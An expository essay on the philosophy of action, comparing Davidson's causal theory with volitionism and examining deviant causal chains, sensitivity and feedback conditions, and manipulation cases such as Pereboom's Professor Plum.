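# Volitionism, Deviant Causal Chains and the Disappearing Agent

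## What do causal theories and volitionism each say an action is?

The central question in the philosophy of action is what makes an event an action, rather than something that merely happens to a person. A voter who raises an arm at a meeting has done something, but a sleeper whose arm goes up because someone is tickling it has not, even if the two arms move in the same way.

Two families of theory offer competing explanations of the difference. Causal theories of action, which descend from the American philosopher Donald Davidson, say that a movement is an intentional action because mental states that make sense of it cause it in the right way. Volitionists say that an act of will, or volition, is the source or core of every bodily action. The families overlap, since some volitionists think that volitions are ordinary links in a causal chain. Others think that a volition needs no cause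 to be an act. An "agent" in these debates is whoever acts.

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein imagined someone raising an arm and asked what remains once we subtract the arm's upward movement. On a reading that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* describes as common but contested, he was asking for the extra factor that is present when a voter raises an arm and absent when a sleeper's arm goes up. Descartes, Hobbes and Hume had each given some version of the answer that a desire, a volition or an act of will causes the movement. Some recent critics doubt that an action breaks down into a movement plus some simpler ingredient. If they are right, most causal and volitionist theories are looking for an ingredient that does not exist.

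### Reasons as causes

By the middle of the twentieth century the simple answer had fallen out of favor. Many philosophers held that a person's reasons could not cause anything. On their view, to use an example from *Reasons, actions, and the will*, someone who says that Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude is not naming a cause of the kneeling. Davidson did more than anyone to overturn this view with his 1963 paper "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", the first essay in his *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001).

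Suppose that Larry goes to Gus the barber because he wants a haircut. Larry has what Davidson called a primary reason, which is a pair of mental states. One is a "pro attitude" toward actions of a certain kind, which can be a matter of wanting, valuing or feeling obliged. The other is a belief that his action is of that kind. Larry wants a haircut and believes that a trip to Gus will get him one. This pair makes sense of the trip by showing what appealed to Larry about going, and it also causes the trip. Someone can act for a primary reason without thinking the action worth doing. Davidson imagined a man with a lifelong yen to drink a can of paint who never thinks, even as he yields, that it would be worth doing.

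Davidson's opponents argued that the second half of this account was impossible. A. I. Melden considered a driver who raises an arm to signal a turn. Melden thought the motive explains the arm-raising by describing it more fully. He argued that the motive cannot be a cause, because a cause must be logically independent of its effect and signalling intentionally already involves wanting to signal. Davidson answered that logical connections hold between descriptions, while causal connections hold between events. A burn can be called a sunburn only if the sun caused it, yet the sun and the burn are separate things. Melden had also asked which event could be the cause, since wants and beliefs are lasting states. Davidson pointed to an obvious one, the driver's noticing that the turn was coming up.

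Another objection was that causes require laws, and no law links reasons to actions, since two people who are threatened may respond quite differently. Davidson agreed that there are no strict laws about reasons as such, but denied that any were needed. If a hurricane reported on page 5 of Tuesday's *Times* causes a catastrophe reported on page 13 of Wednesday's *Tribune*, it would be silly to look for a law connecting page-5 events with page-13 events. A law need only cover the case under some description, perhaps a neurological or physical one.

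These replies show only that reasons could be causes. Davidson's positive argument is a challenge to anyone who denies that they are. Suppose Larry also wants a bottle of cream soda and believes that Gus sells it. He now has two primary reasons, and each makes sense of his trip, but he went for the haircut and not for the soda. Davidson says this is true because the wish for a haircut caused him to go and the wish for soda did not. A rival who explains actions only by making sense of them has two equally good explanations and no way to choose between them. Asking the agent will not always settle the matter either. In another of Davidson's examples, a man who poisons Charles both wants to save him pain and wants him out of the way, and he may be wrong about which motive moved him.

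Some rivals have tried to meet the challenge by appealing to what would have happened otherwise. In an example from Löhrer and Sehon, whose proposal the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, Mary eats asparagus that is both healthy and delicious. If she would have eaten it without the flavour but not without the health benefit, then she ate it for her health. This separates the two reasons but raises the question of why those conditional facts hold. Löhrer and Sehon trace them to the goal-directed structure of the action, and a causal theorist will say that a cause explains them better. Davidson rested his case on the lack of a satisfactory alternative, so a good enough alternative would weaken it.

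Davidson also knew that a movement caused by a primary reason is not always an intentional action. A climber who wants to be rid of the man on his rope might be so unnerved by that wish that he lets go without meaning to. The reason has to cause the movement in the right way, and Davidson gave up his early hope of defining "the right way" without circularity.

### Adding intentions

In 1963 Davidson held that stating the intention with which someone acts redescribes the action and does not name a state of the agent. He changed his mind in his 1978 essay "Intending", because people often intend things they have not begun to do. A man who intends to dig a pit to trap a tiger, but has not started, is already in some state, and Davidson found it incredible that a state of this kind should play no part once the digging starts.

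Davidson thought the state could not just be a desire, because a person may want to go to London next week, be able to go, and still not intend to because he wants other things more. A desire for something sweet counts in favour of an action only in so far as the action is eating something sweet, and the sweet thing may be poisonous. For Davidson, an intention is an all-out judgement that the action is desirable, given what the agent believes about the circumstances. Michael Bratman's work on planning in the 1980s made a related point about control. Someone can want clean teeth, know that this takes a trip to the dentist, and stay at home, because desires, unlike intentions, do not settle what one is going to do.

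In 1992 David Velleman named the resulting view the standard story. On this view, desire and belief jointly cause an intention, and the intention causes the body to move. Velleman objected that the agent seems to be missing from the story. Davidson had counted it a merit of his desire-and-belief account that it did not need a "mysterious act of the will", but once intentions had been added, volitionists could reasonably ask whether the list of causes was complete.

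### What a volition is

A volition is an act of will directed at doing something now. Carl Ginet, a philosopher who defends volitions, begins his account in Ginet (2005), *Volition*, with the experience of pushing with one's arm. He divides this experience into two parts. The arm feels as if it is exerting force, and the person has a sense of making the exertion happen. The second part is the volition. Ginet argues that each part can occur alone. If someone fed the right signals into a person's sensory nerves, the arm would seem to push without the person willing it. If the arm were numb and paralysed, the person could will the push and feel nothing.

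Ginet also uses the paralysed arm to separate volition from desire and intention. If someone is sure that their arm is paralysed but tries to move it anyway, out of curiosity about what failure feels like, Ginet says they have a volition to exert the arm but no desire or intention to exert it. If the arm turned out to be healthy, it would move voluntarily but not intentionally. Willing also differs from having a desire because it is something a person does.

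Plans and decisions differ from volitions mainly in their relation to time. A swimmer can decide all at once to swim another length, but cannot will all at once the many exertions it requires. For Ginet, a volition concerns only the immediate present, and its content changes from moment to moment as the movement unfolds. The agent wills that this very willing should cause a given part of the body to exert roughly so much force in roughly such a direction. The intention sets what the agent is to do, and the volitions guide the body in doing it. Ginet compares willing to turning a steering wheel rather than pressing a button that starts a fixed routine.

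Bayne (2024), in *Against Unconscious Volition*, compares the relation between intention and volition to that between belief and judgement. An intention, like a belief, can persist while nothing is going on in the mind, but a volition exists only while it is actively shaping thought or behaviour. Bayne allows volitions to have contents as broad as pouring a cup of tea, which Ginet would assign to an intention. Both accept that a volition is active, happens at a time, and is about what one is doing at that time, which is enough for a working definition.

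### Volitions as links in the chain

Causal volitionists fit volitions into Davidson's kind of theory. They hold that a volition is a mental event with ordinary causes, and that it is a volition because of its role in setting the body moving. Michael Moore, a philosopher of law, developed such a theory in *Act and Crime* (1993), partly to say what the criminal law should count as an act. Robert Audi examined Moore's theory in detail in *Volition, Intention, and Responsibility* (1994).

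Moore held that volitions are a species of intention. They are "bare" intentions, not reducible to desires and beliefs, and their objects are the simplest bodily motions a person knows how to make. Larry's desire and belief lead to an intention to go into the barber's shop, which leads to volitions to move his legs, which cause his legs to move. Moore called volitions the last executors of everything that comes before them. He posited them for several reasons. They are the remainder in Wittgenstein's subtraction. They also give practical reasoning a conclusion, because Larry can want a haircut and know where to get one without having any attitude whose content is that he goes in. And since people's desires always conflict, something has to resolve the conflict before the body can move.

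Audi was sympathetic to the causal framework and granted that volitions could trigger action. But a trigger has to be an event, and he doubted that intentions are events. Forming an intention is an event, but having one is a state. He suggested that Moore would do better to identify volitions with tryings, which are events and have the further advantage that people can try to do something even when they think success very unlikely.

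Audi was less accommodating about the claim that volitions resolve conflicts between wants. Suppose a parent wants a teenage child to be both independent and obedient, and finally lends the child the car. If a volition resolved the conflict, we still need to explain why the parent formed that volition and not its opposite. Presumably the parent had some new thought, perhaps that lending the car would serve both aims. In that case the thought resolved the conflict and produced the volition. This seems right, and it means that Moore's volitions only carry out resolutions reached in some other way.

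Volitions may not be needed even to trigger an action. In one of Audi's examples, Mary means to drop a key down a stairwell to someone below. She watches it swing, sees it come to rest above the waiting hands, and lets go. Her seeing the key in position is an event, and it appears to set her fingers in motion, much as noticing the turn prompted Davidson's driver to act. Moore could insist that a volition came in between, too familiar for Mary to notice. He thought that people learn skills by consciously willing each movement, and that the willing may well continue after they stop being aware of it. Audi compared habits to trenches in a waterlogged yard, which take a shovel to dig but then carry the water without one.

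Introspection is weak evidence about whether actions involve volitions. Audi observed that people who look for a volition may produce one by looking, so finding one proves little. On Moore's account of skill, neither does failing to find one. Audi concluded that volitions may be common but that the concept of action does not require them, which seems a fair reading of such evidence.

Anarchic hand syndrome, which follows certain brain injuries, raises a further difficulty for any definition by causal role. One of the patient's hands grasps doorknobs, or lifts tea that the patient knows is too hot to drink, while the patient tries to hold it back. Something in the patient initiates and guides these movements toward a goal, but Bayne denies that it is a volition because it is not properly connected with the patient's own intentions and beliefs. If Bayne is right, a causal volitionist has to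 add to the definition that the volition belongs to the agent, since causing the body to move does not by itself make it the agent's.

### Volitions as acts in their own right

Non-causal volitionists avoid this kind of definition. Their view depends on the idea of a basic action, something one does without doing it by doing something else. Suppose a man unknowingly alerts a prowler by turning on a light, which he does by flipping a switch, which he does by moving his finger. Moving his finger is the basic action. Davidson called such actions primitive and held that they are bodily movements, generously understood. He also held that the man performs only one action, which is intentional under some descriptions and not under others, and concluded that "we never do more than move our bodies: the rest is up to nature."

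Hugh McCann argues that the basic action is willing, which lies behind both physical exertion and bodily movement. John Duncan's 2002 review of McCann's *The Works of Agency* explains the argument using John Wilkes Booth, who shot Abraham Lincoln. If something had unexpectedly held Booth's trigger finger still, he would have become aware of his physical exertion, so the exertion is more basic than the movement. As evidence that willing lies behind the exertion, McCann cites people with paralysis who, on his interpretation, will to use their muscles and get no result.

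Davidson had a reply to one version of this argument. He said that whatever a person does that makes his finger move is his moving his finger, and no earlier act is needed. This works well when the finger moves, but it is less convincing for the paralysed patient, who seems to have done something although nothing moved. However, Davidson counted mental acts such as deciding as primitive actions, so he could accept that the patient's attempt is an act without accepting that a similar act underlies every ordinary movement.

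In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle objected to volitions on the grounds that if an act is voluntary only because an act of will produced it, then that act of will needs another to produce it, and so on forever. The usual reply is that only bodily actions need a volition as their source, because willing is already an act and does not need an earlier willing to make it one.

The non-causal view differs most from Moore's on what makes willing an act. The Information Philosopher website quotes Ginet's view that a simple mental event is an action if and only if it has a certain felt quality, which he calls "actish". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incompatibilist (Nondeterministic) Theories of Free Will*, McCann holds that the activeness of a basic act is part of its nature and does not reduce to anything else. For both, a volition is an act because of its intrinsic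 character, whatever came before it.

Non-causal volitionism does not imply that volitions have no causes. A figure on a blackboard is a triangle because of its shape, even though somebody drew it. In the same way, a non-causal volitionist can agree that a brain event caused a particular volition but deny that this made it an act. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, non-causal theories of free action are similarly divided, with some requiring that a free action be uncaused and others allowing causes that do not determine it. David Palmer, in a 2021 abstract on PhilArchive, defends the view that free actions must be uncaused against the objection that nobody can control whether an uncaused event occurs. This objection has much less force against someone who merely leaves causes out of the definition of action.

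Ginet says that volitions cause the body's exertions, so the label "non-causal" does not apply to what happens after the volition either. In his account of opening a door, the volition causes the arm's push, and the push causes the door to open.

McCann (1998) argues that intention and action stand in a non-causal relation, so that the content of a person's reasons explains their willing. This view again faces Davidson's challenge. Both of Larry's reasons have suitable contents, so McCann needs to say what makes the haircut, and not the soda, the reason for which Larry willed his legs to move.

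### Two kinds of causation

The causation discussed so far has been event causation, in which one event (or the onset of a state) brings about another. When people say that a brick broke a window, they mean that the brick's movement caused the breaking. Davidson and Moore use only event causation. In agent causation, a persisting thing, such as a person, causes an event, and this does not consist in some event in that person's life causing it. Roderick Chisholm defended agent causation in the 1960s, and Timothy O'Connor has done so more recently. Ginet uses its language, with heavy qualifications, to describe how willing feels, but does not base his theory on it. E. J. Lowe, who also gives volitions a central place, adds causation by the agent.

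Davidson argued that agent causation explains nothing about basic actions. Suppose an agent causes his finger to move. If this causing is a separate event from the action, then it is either an earlier action, in which case moving the finger was not a basic action, or a causing that is not a doing, which is more obscure than what it was meant to explain. If it is not a separate event, then saying that the agent caused the action is just saying that he was its agent.

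Ginet's summary of O'Connor suggests a way between these alternatives. On O'Connor's view, the agent causes the event with which the action begins, rather than the whole action, and the action includes the agent's causing of that event. This avoids the regress but does not answer Davidson's other complaint. A claim that a brick caused something can be expanded into an account of two events and a law connecting them, but a claim that an agent caused something cannot be expanded this way.

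## How can the right mental states cause the right movement without any action?

Davidson's 1973 essay "Freedom to Act" describes a climber who wants to be rid of the weight and danger of the man on his rope, and knows that loosening his hold would rid him of both. This want and belief unnerve him so much that his hold loosens. Together they make sense of letting go, and they cause his hand to open, which is all the simple causal theory requires. But he never chose to let go, and he did not do so intentionally. The example shows why a reason has to cause a movement "in the right way". Philosophers call causal routes like the climber's deviant, or wayward.

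Harry Frankfurt described a similar case in "The Problem of Action" (1978). A man at a party intends to spill his drink, the agreed signal for his confederates to begin a robbery. This plan makes him so anxious that his hand trembles and the drink spills. He has not given the signal, although his confederates see the spill they were waiting for.

Frankfurt thought such cases were easy to produce. *Frankfurt's Further Objections to Causal Theories of Action*, a set of lecture slides, quotes his claim that any causes a theorist names as sufficient for action may instead lead to "a mere bodily movement". Such a case keeps the causes and the movement but puts something like a fit of nerves between them. Frankfurt blamed the assumption that actions differ from mere happenings only in their prior causes. He argued that a theory that considers only those causes leaves it possible for a person to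 lose all connection with his body's movements at the moment his action begins.

### Deviance before and after the action

Sometimes the causal chain becomes deviant only after the agent has acted. In a case that Davidson took from Daniel Bennett, a man tries to kill someone by shooting at him. He misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the intended victim to death. The gunman wanted this death and his shot caused it, yet most people would deny that he killed the victim intentionally. Unlike the climber, however, he certainly did something, because he intentionally aimed, pulled the trigger and shot at a man.

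This is consequential deviance, which lies between an action and its result. The climber and the man at the party are cases of basic deviance, which lies between the mental state and the bodily movement, so that no action occurs. Consequential deviance can also occur inside the body. Geert Keil, in *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?*, cites Ralf Stoecker's example of a man who tries to cure his nausea by injecting himself with a drug that has no effect. He is so clumsy with the needle that the pain makes him vomit, and the vomiting settles his stomach. The chain deviates only after he has acted, so this is consequential deviance, as in the case of the pigs.

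Whether Roderick Chisholm's 1966 example involves an action depends on how it is told. A nephew wants to kill his uncle to inherit a fortune. While driving, he runs over a pedestrian who, unknown to him, is the uncle. In *Deviant causal chains and causal processes* (2005), the desire agitates the nephew so much that he loses control of the car. If the agitation jerks his hands on the wheel, the fatal swerve is no more an action than the climber's letting go. Keil describes the nephew as a reckless driver and treats the case as a clear example of intentional action. On that telling, the nephew is still driving, and only the killing of his uncle is unintentional.

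The nephew's ignorance of who is in the road adds a complication, which Davidson brought out with a variation on Oedipus. Suppose Oedipus is hurrying to kill his father, and kills an old man who is blocking the road in order to clear his way. The old man is his father. Oedipus wanted to kill his father, and this desire caused him to do it, but he did not kill his father intentionally. The blow lands as he means it to, but he is mistaken about whom he is hitting. Christoph Lumer, whom Keil cites, therefore thinks "deviant causal chain" is strictly a misnomer for such cases.

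It is basic deviance that threatens a theory of action itself. Davidson counted an event as an action if it is intentional under at least one description, and what the gunman did is intentional under the description "pulling the trigger." The causal theorist was therefore right to think that the gunman acted, though the case of the pigs shows that the theorist needs a better account of which results a person brings about intentionally. The climber's loosening grip is not intentional under any description, so a theorist who says that a movement is an action whenever a suitable reason causes it counts something that merely happened to the climber as something he did.

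Davidson was unsure whether the problem of deviant external chains could be overcome, and thought the problem of deviant internal ones insurmountable. Keil thinks the external chains are harder, because physiologists might one day find something unusual in how the climber's nerves and muscles worked, but would find nothing wrong with the gunman, whose body did just what it should. Keil may be right, but a theory that could handle only external chains, such as the one with the pigs, would still not tell us what an action is.

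### Why adding an intention does not help

The climber in Davidson's story has only a wish and a belief, and never decides to let go. His case may therefore seem to be a problem only for a causal theory that leaves out intentions, and one that the standard story can handle better by adding them.

Requiring an intention rather than a wish does not solve the problem, because the climber can become unnerved after forming one. Suppose he decides to let go now, but before he does, the enormity of his decision makes his hands go weak and the rope slips. Keil points out that the original example is easy to modify in this way. The climber's intention to let go immediately causes his hold to loosen, but he still has not let go intentionally. The man at the party was in the same position, since he fully intended to spill his drink.

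Barry (2009), in *Intentional Action, Deviance, and Causation*, describes Robyn, who wants her cat off the windowsill and intends to wave her hand in its face. She knows that the cat lashes out when it has to do something it dislikes, and reflecting on her intention unnerves her so that her hand shakes. The cat sees the shaking hand and leaps down. In Barry's consequential version, Robyn does wave, but the wave brings down a badly installed ceiling fan before the cat notices her hand, and the crash frightens the cat away.

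Keil reports variants of the climber case by Alfred Mele in which the causal chain goes wrong even later. In one, the climber's intention sends signals toward his muscles, but the signals never reach them and unnerve him instead. In another, the signals arrive and his fingers begin to move, but feeling them move unnerves him so that his grip gives way. Mele denies that the climber drops his partner intentionally even in the second case, because the loosening of his grip does not simply continue the movement he had begun.

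Davidson had already considered requiring that the climber's want and belief cause a further want, the want to loosen his hold. He said this would still leave open how the want and belief caused the further want, and how the further want caused the hand to open. The same problem arises for any state added to the chain, because the link before it or the link after it can go wrong.

Barry thinks that philosophers who explain actions by goals rather than causes have a parallel problem. Robyn's goal explains why the cat moved, yet she did not move the cat intentionally, so the goal must explain the movement in the wrong way. This argument seems too quick, because someone who holds that an action is behaviour directed at a goal can reply that Robyn's trembling was not directed at anything. They still have to say what directs a movement at a goal, if a cause does not, but the trembling hand is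 not itself a counterexample to their view.

### Davidson's pessimism

A natural answer is that the mental states must cause the movement through reasoning. The climber's want and belief would have to lead him to conclude that letting go was worth doing, and this conclusion would have to lead him to let go. In "Psychology as Philosophy" (1974), Davidson objected that the reasoning must also meet some standard of rationality. To state that standard, a theorist would have to explain how a person reaches a decision when evidence and desires conflict. Davidson doubted that anyone could do this, and was certain that no one could do it without notions such as evidence and good reasons for believing. These go beyond belief, desire and cause, the only notions the theory was supposed to use.

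Davidson also argued that no one could list all the conditions that exclude deviant chains. With such a list, we could say that whenever these conditions hold, there is an intentional action of a certain kind, without using the word "cause". He called the unavoidable mention of causality "a cloak for ignorance", meaning that we rely on it when we lack detailed and accurate laws. A complete list would therefore give us a law connecting mental states with behaviour, and he held that there are no strict laws of this sort.

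Davidson meant by a serious law one that lets us tell in advance whether its conditions hold. For example, we can check for a vacuum before we apply the law for how fast a body falls in one. He contrasted this with the truism that a man who wants to eat an acorn omelette generally will, if he has the opportunity and no other desire overrides. Often we can tell that another desire overrides only because the man does not eat the omelette. A man may also fail to act because he never connects his desire for something with his belief that a certain act is the best way to get it, much as he may fail to draw a conclusion that follows from his beliefs.

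Davidson thought that more research would not remove these gaps. To say what someone believes or wants, we have to fit the attitude into a largely consistent and rational pattern of other attitudes, and physicists impose no such requirement on the things they describe. He illustrated this with an experiment he ran with Merrill Carlsmith, in which subjects chose between the same pairs of options over several sessions. The options were complex enough to hide the repetition. At first, people sometimes preferred one option to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. These inconsistencies faded without any reward or feedback, and after six sessions every subject was close to perfectly consistent. But when Davidson took each person's real preference to be the option they had chosen most often over all the sessions, he found almost no inconsistency even at the start. He concluded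 that it is very easy to interpret people's choices as rational, and that we can hardly make sense of preferences in any other way.

The experiment shows that choosing can change later choices, so a theory that treats preferences as fixed will predict badly. It leaves open whether another theory could track the changes, although Davidson could not construct one and gave up experimental psychology.

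The argument about laws also has a gap. A definition of sunburn lets us classify burns, but not predict who will burn or when. Likewise, a definition of intentional action might let us classify movements that have already happened by how they came about, without letting us predict that anyone with certain desires will move. If so, a theorist could spell out "the right way" without discovering a law of behaviour. Davidson's other objection, that the account would have to take notions like good reasons for granted, does not depend on this step and seems stronger.

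Davidson kept the causal theory. He held that he had reduced action to familiar things without defining it, even if nobody can say exactly which causal relations are the right ones. This leaves volitionists an opening, since he cannot say what distinguishes the climber who loses his grip from one who lets go.

### What does a deviant chain deviate from?

Keil shares Davidson's pessimism about defining the right way, but thinks philosophers have skipped the earlier and less than obvious question of what a deviant chain deviates from.

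A deviant causal chain follows the course of nature, since nothing that happens to the climber or the pigs breaks a natural law. Keil compares deviant chains to the side effects of a medicine, which differ from its other effects only in being unwanted, and no physical property corresponds to being unwanted. Saying that a deviant chain departs from the normal course of events doesn't help unless someone can say what makes a course of events normal.

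Appealing to the agent's plan looks more promising. Jerome Shaffer suggested that a person intentionally brings about an end that requires some means only if they also intentionally bring about the means. The nephew does not run over a pedestrian as a means of killing his uncle, so he does not kill his uncle intentionally. More generally, one might say that the gunman planned for a bullet, not pigs, to kill his victim.

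Keil objects that plans are too sparse to determine which causal chains are deviant, because almost nothing happens exactly as planned. Suppose a footballer shoots at goal and the goalkeeper touches the ball, which changes course slightly and goes in. The footballer did not foresee this, but he still scored intentionally, as Ginet says. So a mismatch with the agent's expectations is not enough to make a chain deviant. A chain can also be deviant without such a mismatch. The gunman had not noticed the pigs, so nothing in his plan ruled them out. Keil compares a plan to a novel. If Flaubert does not say whether Emma Bovary has a mole on her right shoulder, there is no fact of the matter, whereas a real shoulder either has a mole or does not. Plans likewise leave countless details open, and only some of the ways events can fill them in are deviant.

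Plans help even less with basic deviance. In *The Appropiate Causation of Intentional Basic Actions*, Pears describes a resentful servant who is carrying an expensive vase and wants to break it. The desire makes him nervous, and his nervousness makes him drop it. Pears calls the causes leading up to and including a bodily movement "the vestibule of agency". Beyond the vestibule, a deviant chain will often conflict with what the agent intended, as when a gunman means to stop his enemy's heart with a bullet but the noise of the shot stops it instead. Inside the vestibule, the agent usually has no intention for the chain to conflict with, because someone who intends to open his hand intends nothing about the nerve impulses that will open it. Pears asks whether the servant might have a general intention to produce whatever causes will lead to the movement, just as someone who buys matches from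 a vending machine intends the hidden mechanism to work in whatever way produces the box. But such a general intention would not exclude nervousness, which also leads to the movement.

Keil argues that we can tell what a chain deviated from only afterwards. Beforehand, the gunman could assume only that things would go smoothly. Once he has seen the pigs, he can make his intention more specific and truthfully say that he did not mean to do it that way. On this view, a deviant chain departs from the course of events that would have matched the intention as the agent later specifies it. Keil considers this a problem for the causal theory, because what the agent says afterwards cannot have caused the movement.

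One worry is that the agent might say anything. Keil answers by adopting Lumer's test of whether the agent would have gone ahead in the same way if he had known about the complication. The footballer would have, so he scored intentionally. Keil adds that the agent's state of mind while deliberating already fixed the answer he would have given. This makes the account more credible but less damaging to causal theories. If something in the agent's mind beforehand settles which chains are deviant, a causal theorist may be able to appeal to it, though perhaps not as a cause of the movement.

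The account also fits the gunman better than the climber. The gunman says he did not mean to do it like that, while the climber would say he did not do it at all. We cannot ask whether the climber would have gone ahead with his plan of action, because he had none.

### The constraint on any causal solution

The most natural description of the climber is that he lost control of his hands. In *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, Di Nucci argues that examples of both kinds persuade us only because control is missing from them. The climber does not control his grip, and nobody can control a herd of wild pigs. Di Nucci argues that if control is necessary for action, then desires, beliefs and intentions that cause a movement cannot be the whole account. But he accepts that this does not refute the causal theory, since a causal theorist might be able to explain control in other terms.

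According to Keil, John Bishop held in *Natural Agency* (1989) that a causal analysis of action is satisfactory only if it does not mention actions, agent causation or exercises of control. Controlling one's hand, in the ordinary sense, is already doing something, so a theorist who says that a movement is an action when the agent controls it explains one action in terms of another. "Guiding" a movement raises the same difficulty, unless the theorist can say what guiding consists of without presupposing somebody who acts. Keil thinks that many proposed solutions break Bishop's rule.

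The constraint applies to anyone who wants to define action without presupposing it. Barry points out that a causal theorist need not attempt this, and can hold that goals and reasons cause actions without claiming that talk of goals reduces to anything else. Davidson took this modest position and left "the right way" unexplained. Other causal theorists have tried to explain it within Bishop's limits, mostly by seeking a kind of control that consists only of causes and effects.

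## Can the causal theory solve the problem without volitions?

The climber's intention opens his hand by making him nervous, so the most direct repair is to rule out such intermediate causes. Myles Brand proposed this in 1984. In a passage that Keil quotes, Brand allowed "no causal space between the mental antecedent and the beginning of the physiological chain." On this view, the opening of the climber's hand is not an action.

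Keil objects that this condition also excludes real actions. There is normally a gap in space and time between a mental state and a movement, since signals take time to travel from the brain to the hand. Brand could allow some events in the gap and forbid others, but he would have to say which ones, and that was the original problem.

Brand might reply that nerve signals belong to the physiological chain, and that he rules out only events before that chain begins. Ordinary actions would then meet his condition, but so could the climber's loss of grip. Suppose the climber's intention directly triggers a surge of adrenaline, with no anxious thought in between, and the adrenaline makes his hand shake. The physiological chain begins at once, but he still has not let go intentionally. Mele's climber who loses his grip only after his fingers start to move also satisfies the condition, because his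 chain begins properly.

Bishop raised a more basic doubt, asking whether "proximate" causation makes any more sense than "proximate" points on a line. Between any two points on a line there is another. If causal processes are continuous in the same way, no event in them comes immediately before another.

Dorothy Mitchell proposed in 1982 that the intention must still be present when the person acts. This deals with a climber whose horror at his plan drives it from his mind before his hand opens. Bishop replied that even a concurrent intention could cause the movement in the wrong way at the last minute. A climber might still intend to let go when that very intention shakes his hand loose. His intention and movement would then coincide, but he would have no more control over his hand than the first climber had.

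In 2003, Mele suggested imagining agents whose bodies rule out such cases. In these agents, a new intention to act immediately sends signals to the right muscles, and any outside interference with the normal processes of guidance shuts down the whole system for controlling movement. A nervous climber of this kind would not drop his partner, because he would not move at all. Mele left open whether human beings are like this. Even if they are, his description relies on "normal processes of guidance", and a causal theorist still has to say what those are.

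### Matching the movement to the intention

Christopher Peacocke, in 1979, and later Bishop proposed a sensitivity condition, which requires that if the intention had been different, the movement it caused would have been different in a corresponding way. A climber who lets go on purpose with his right hand would have opened his left hand if he had intended that, and would have let the rope out slowly if he had intended that instead. The nervous climber's hand would have shaken loose in the same way whichever of these he had intended.

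Markus Schlosser proposed a similar test in 2007, which required an intention to cause a movement in virtue of its content. He argued that the climber's intention fails this test because it works through nervousness, which has no content. Di Nucci objects that the content of the climber's intention does matter. An intention to have a drink after the climb would have calmed him, if anything, whereas an intention to kill his partner would make a half-decent person lose his grip. It is no coincidence that he becomes nervous, or that a nervous climber's hold loosens.

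This is a good objection to Schlosser, but it does not refute the sensitivity condition. The climber is nervous because he intends something terrible, whichever hand he means to open and however fast, so his movement does not vary with his intention in the way that Peacocke and Bishop require.

The condition should not require too much detail. Torbjörn Tännsjö pointed out that when someone kicks a ball, many small movements of the leg are not responses to the content of the wish to kick it. A causal theorist can answer that a movement needs to vary with the intention only in the respects the intention specifies. Someone can intentionally kick a ball without intentionally lifting their leg exactly twelve centimetres.

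Keil also complains that Davidson treated causation as a relation between events that holds however we describe them, while sensitivity concerns what an intention is an intention to do. This gives a causal theorist a reason to disagree with Davidson about causation, but it does not show that the condition is false. Keil further objects that people deciding what to do cannot know how their bodies would have moved if they had intended something else. This seems to miss the point, because an agent can meet the condition without knowing it.

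### Chains that run through another person

Peacocke himself described a movement that satisfies the sensitivity condition but apparently is not an action. A neurophysiologist reads a patient's intention from the state of her brain and decides to stimulate her nerves so that her body does exactly what she intended. If she had intended something else, he would have produced that. Peacocke denied that the movement is her intentional action, because she did not originate it. Bishop called causal chains of this kind heteromesial, meaning that they run from an agent's intention to her movement through a second agent's intentional actions.

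Peacocke responded by requiring that the chain not run through another person's intentions. Bishop thought this excluded too much. He imagined an assistant who holds together the wires that connect a patient's nerves. The patient's movements depend on the assistant's intentional action, but they still seem to be her own actions, since the assistant does only what healthy nerves would do. *Agential Systems and Basic Causal Deviance*, a paper on Bishop's theory, also objects that Peacocke's rule is arbitrary. A causal theorist who accepts chains that pass through nerves and wires needs a reason to reject chains that pass through people.

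Bishop's reason concerns feedback. Most actions take time, and people adjust them as they go, using information about where their limbs are. This information goes to the neurophysiologist in his own case, but to the patient in the assistant's case. Bishop therefore arrived at three conditions for a basic intentional action, which he called the "Final Breakthrough". The agent has an intention to do something, the intention causes matching behaviour through a mechanism that satisfies the sensitivity condition, and any feedback signal that returns to someone's central mental processes returns to the agent's.

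*Agential Systems and Basic Causal Deviance* offers two counterexamples to Bishop's conditions. In one, the neurophysiologist passes the feedback on to the patient. Both of them then receive it, so the conditions are met, but the neurophysiologist is still choosing the patient's movements. If he can carry signals from her brain to her body, there seems to be no reason why he could not also carry feedback from her body to her brain.

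In the other counterexample, mirrors and fake images give the patient misleading information about her movements, and she happens to move as she intends. In a 1963 experiment, T. I. Nielsen showed people another person's hand moving exactly as their own did, and they believed it was theirs. The paper concludes that Bishop would have to require the feedback to come from the movement itself, and then explain when information comes from its source in the right way. This case is weaker than the first. People can move their arms in the dark, and if someone's arm would have moved differently had she intended it to, she does not seem to move it by accident, even if she is looking at the wrong arm.

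The relayed feedback case suggests that the relevant factor is who can decide on a different movement. The neurophysiologist can make the patient's arm move differently, whereas the assistant can only stop it by dropping the wires. A causal theorist might therefore require that the movement would have varied with the agent's intention and would not have varied in the same way with anyone else's. Bishop came close to this requirement when he said that it remains up to the neurophysiologist how the patient's body moves, even if he adopts a general policy of matching her intentions.

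In *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, Buckareff (2025) applies the idea of heteromesial chains to a dispute about free will. Derk Pereboom has argued that nobody is morally responsible for their actions if earlier causes determine them. He imagines four cases in which Professor Plum murders Ms. White. In the first, neuroscientists press a button just before Plum starts to deliberate, which makes his reasoning more selfish and ensures that he decides to kill her. In the second, neuroscientists created Plum and programmed him to reason selfishly. In the third, his upbringing determined him to reason that way, and in the fourth he is an ordinary person in a world where causes determine everything. Pereboom says that Plum is not responsible in the first case, that nothing important changes from each case to the next, and that he is therefore not responsible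 in the fourth.

Buckareff replies that the first case is different because Plum does not decide anything. Plum intends to make up his mind, the neuroscientists intervene, and he ends up with the intention they wanted him to have. The case has the same structure as Peacocke's, since the chain from Plum's intention to its outcome runs through other people's intentions. The neuroscientists do not have to want exactly what Plum wants. If Maria intends to give money to Oxfam, and a neuroscientist who wants her to give to any famine charity intervenes to make sure she does, the chain is still heteromesial. An automatic device could also take the neuroscientists' place, because it would be carrying out its designer's intentions.

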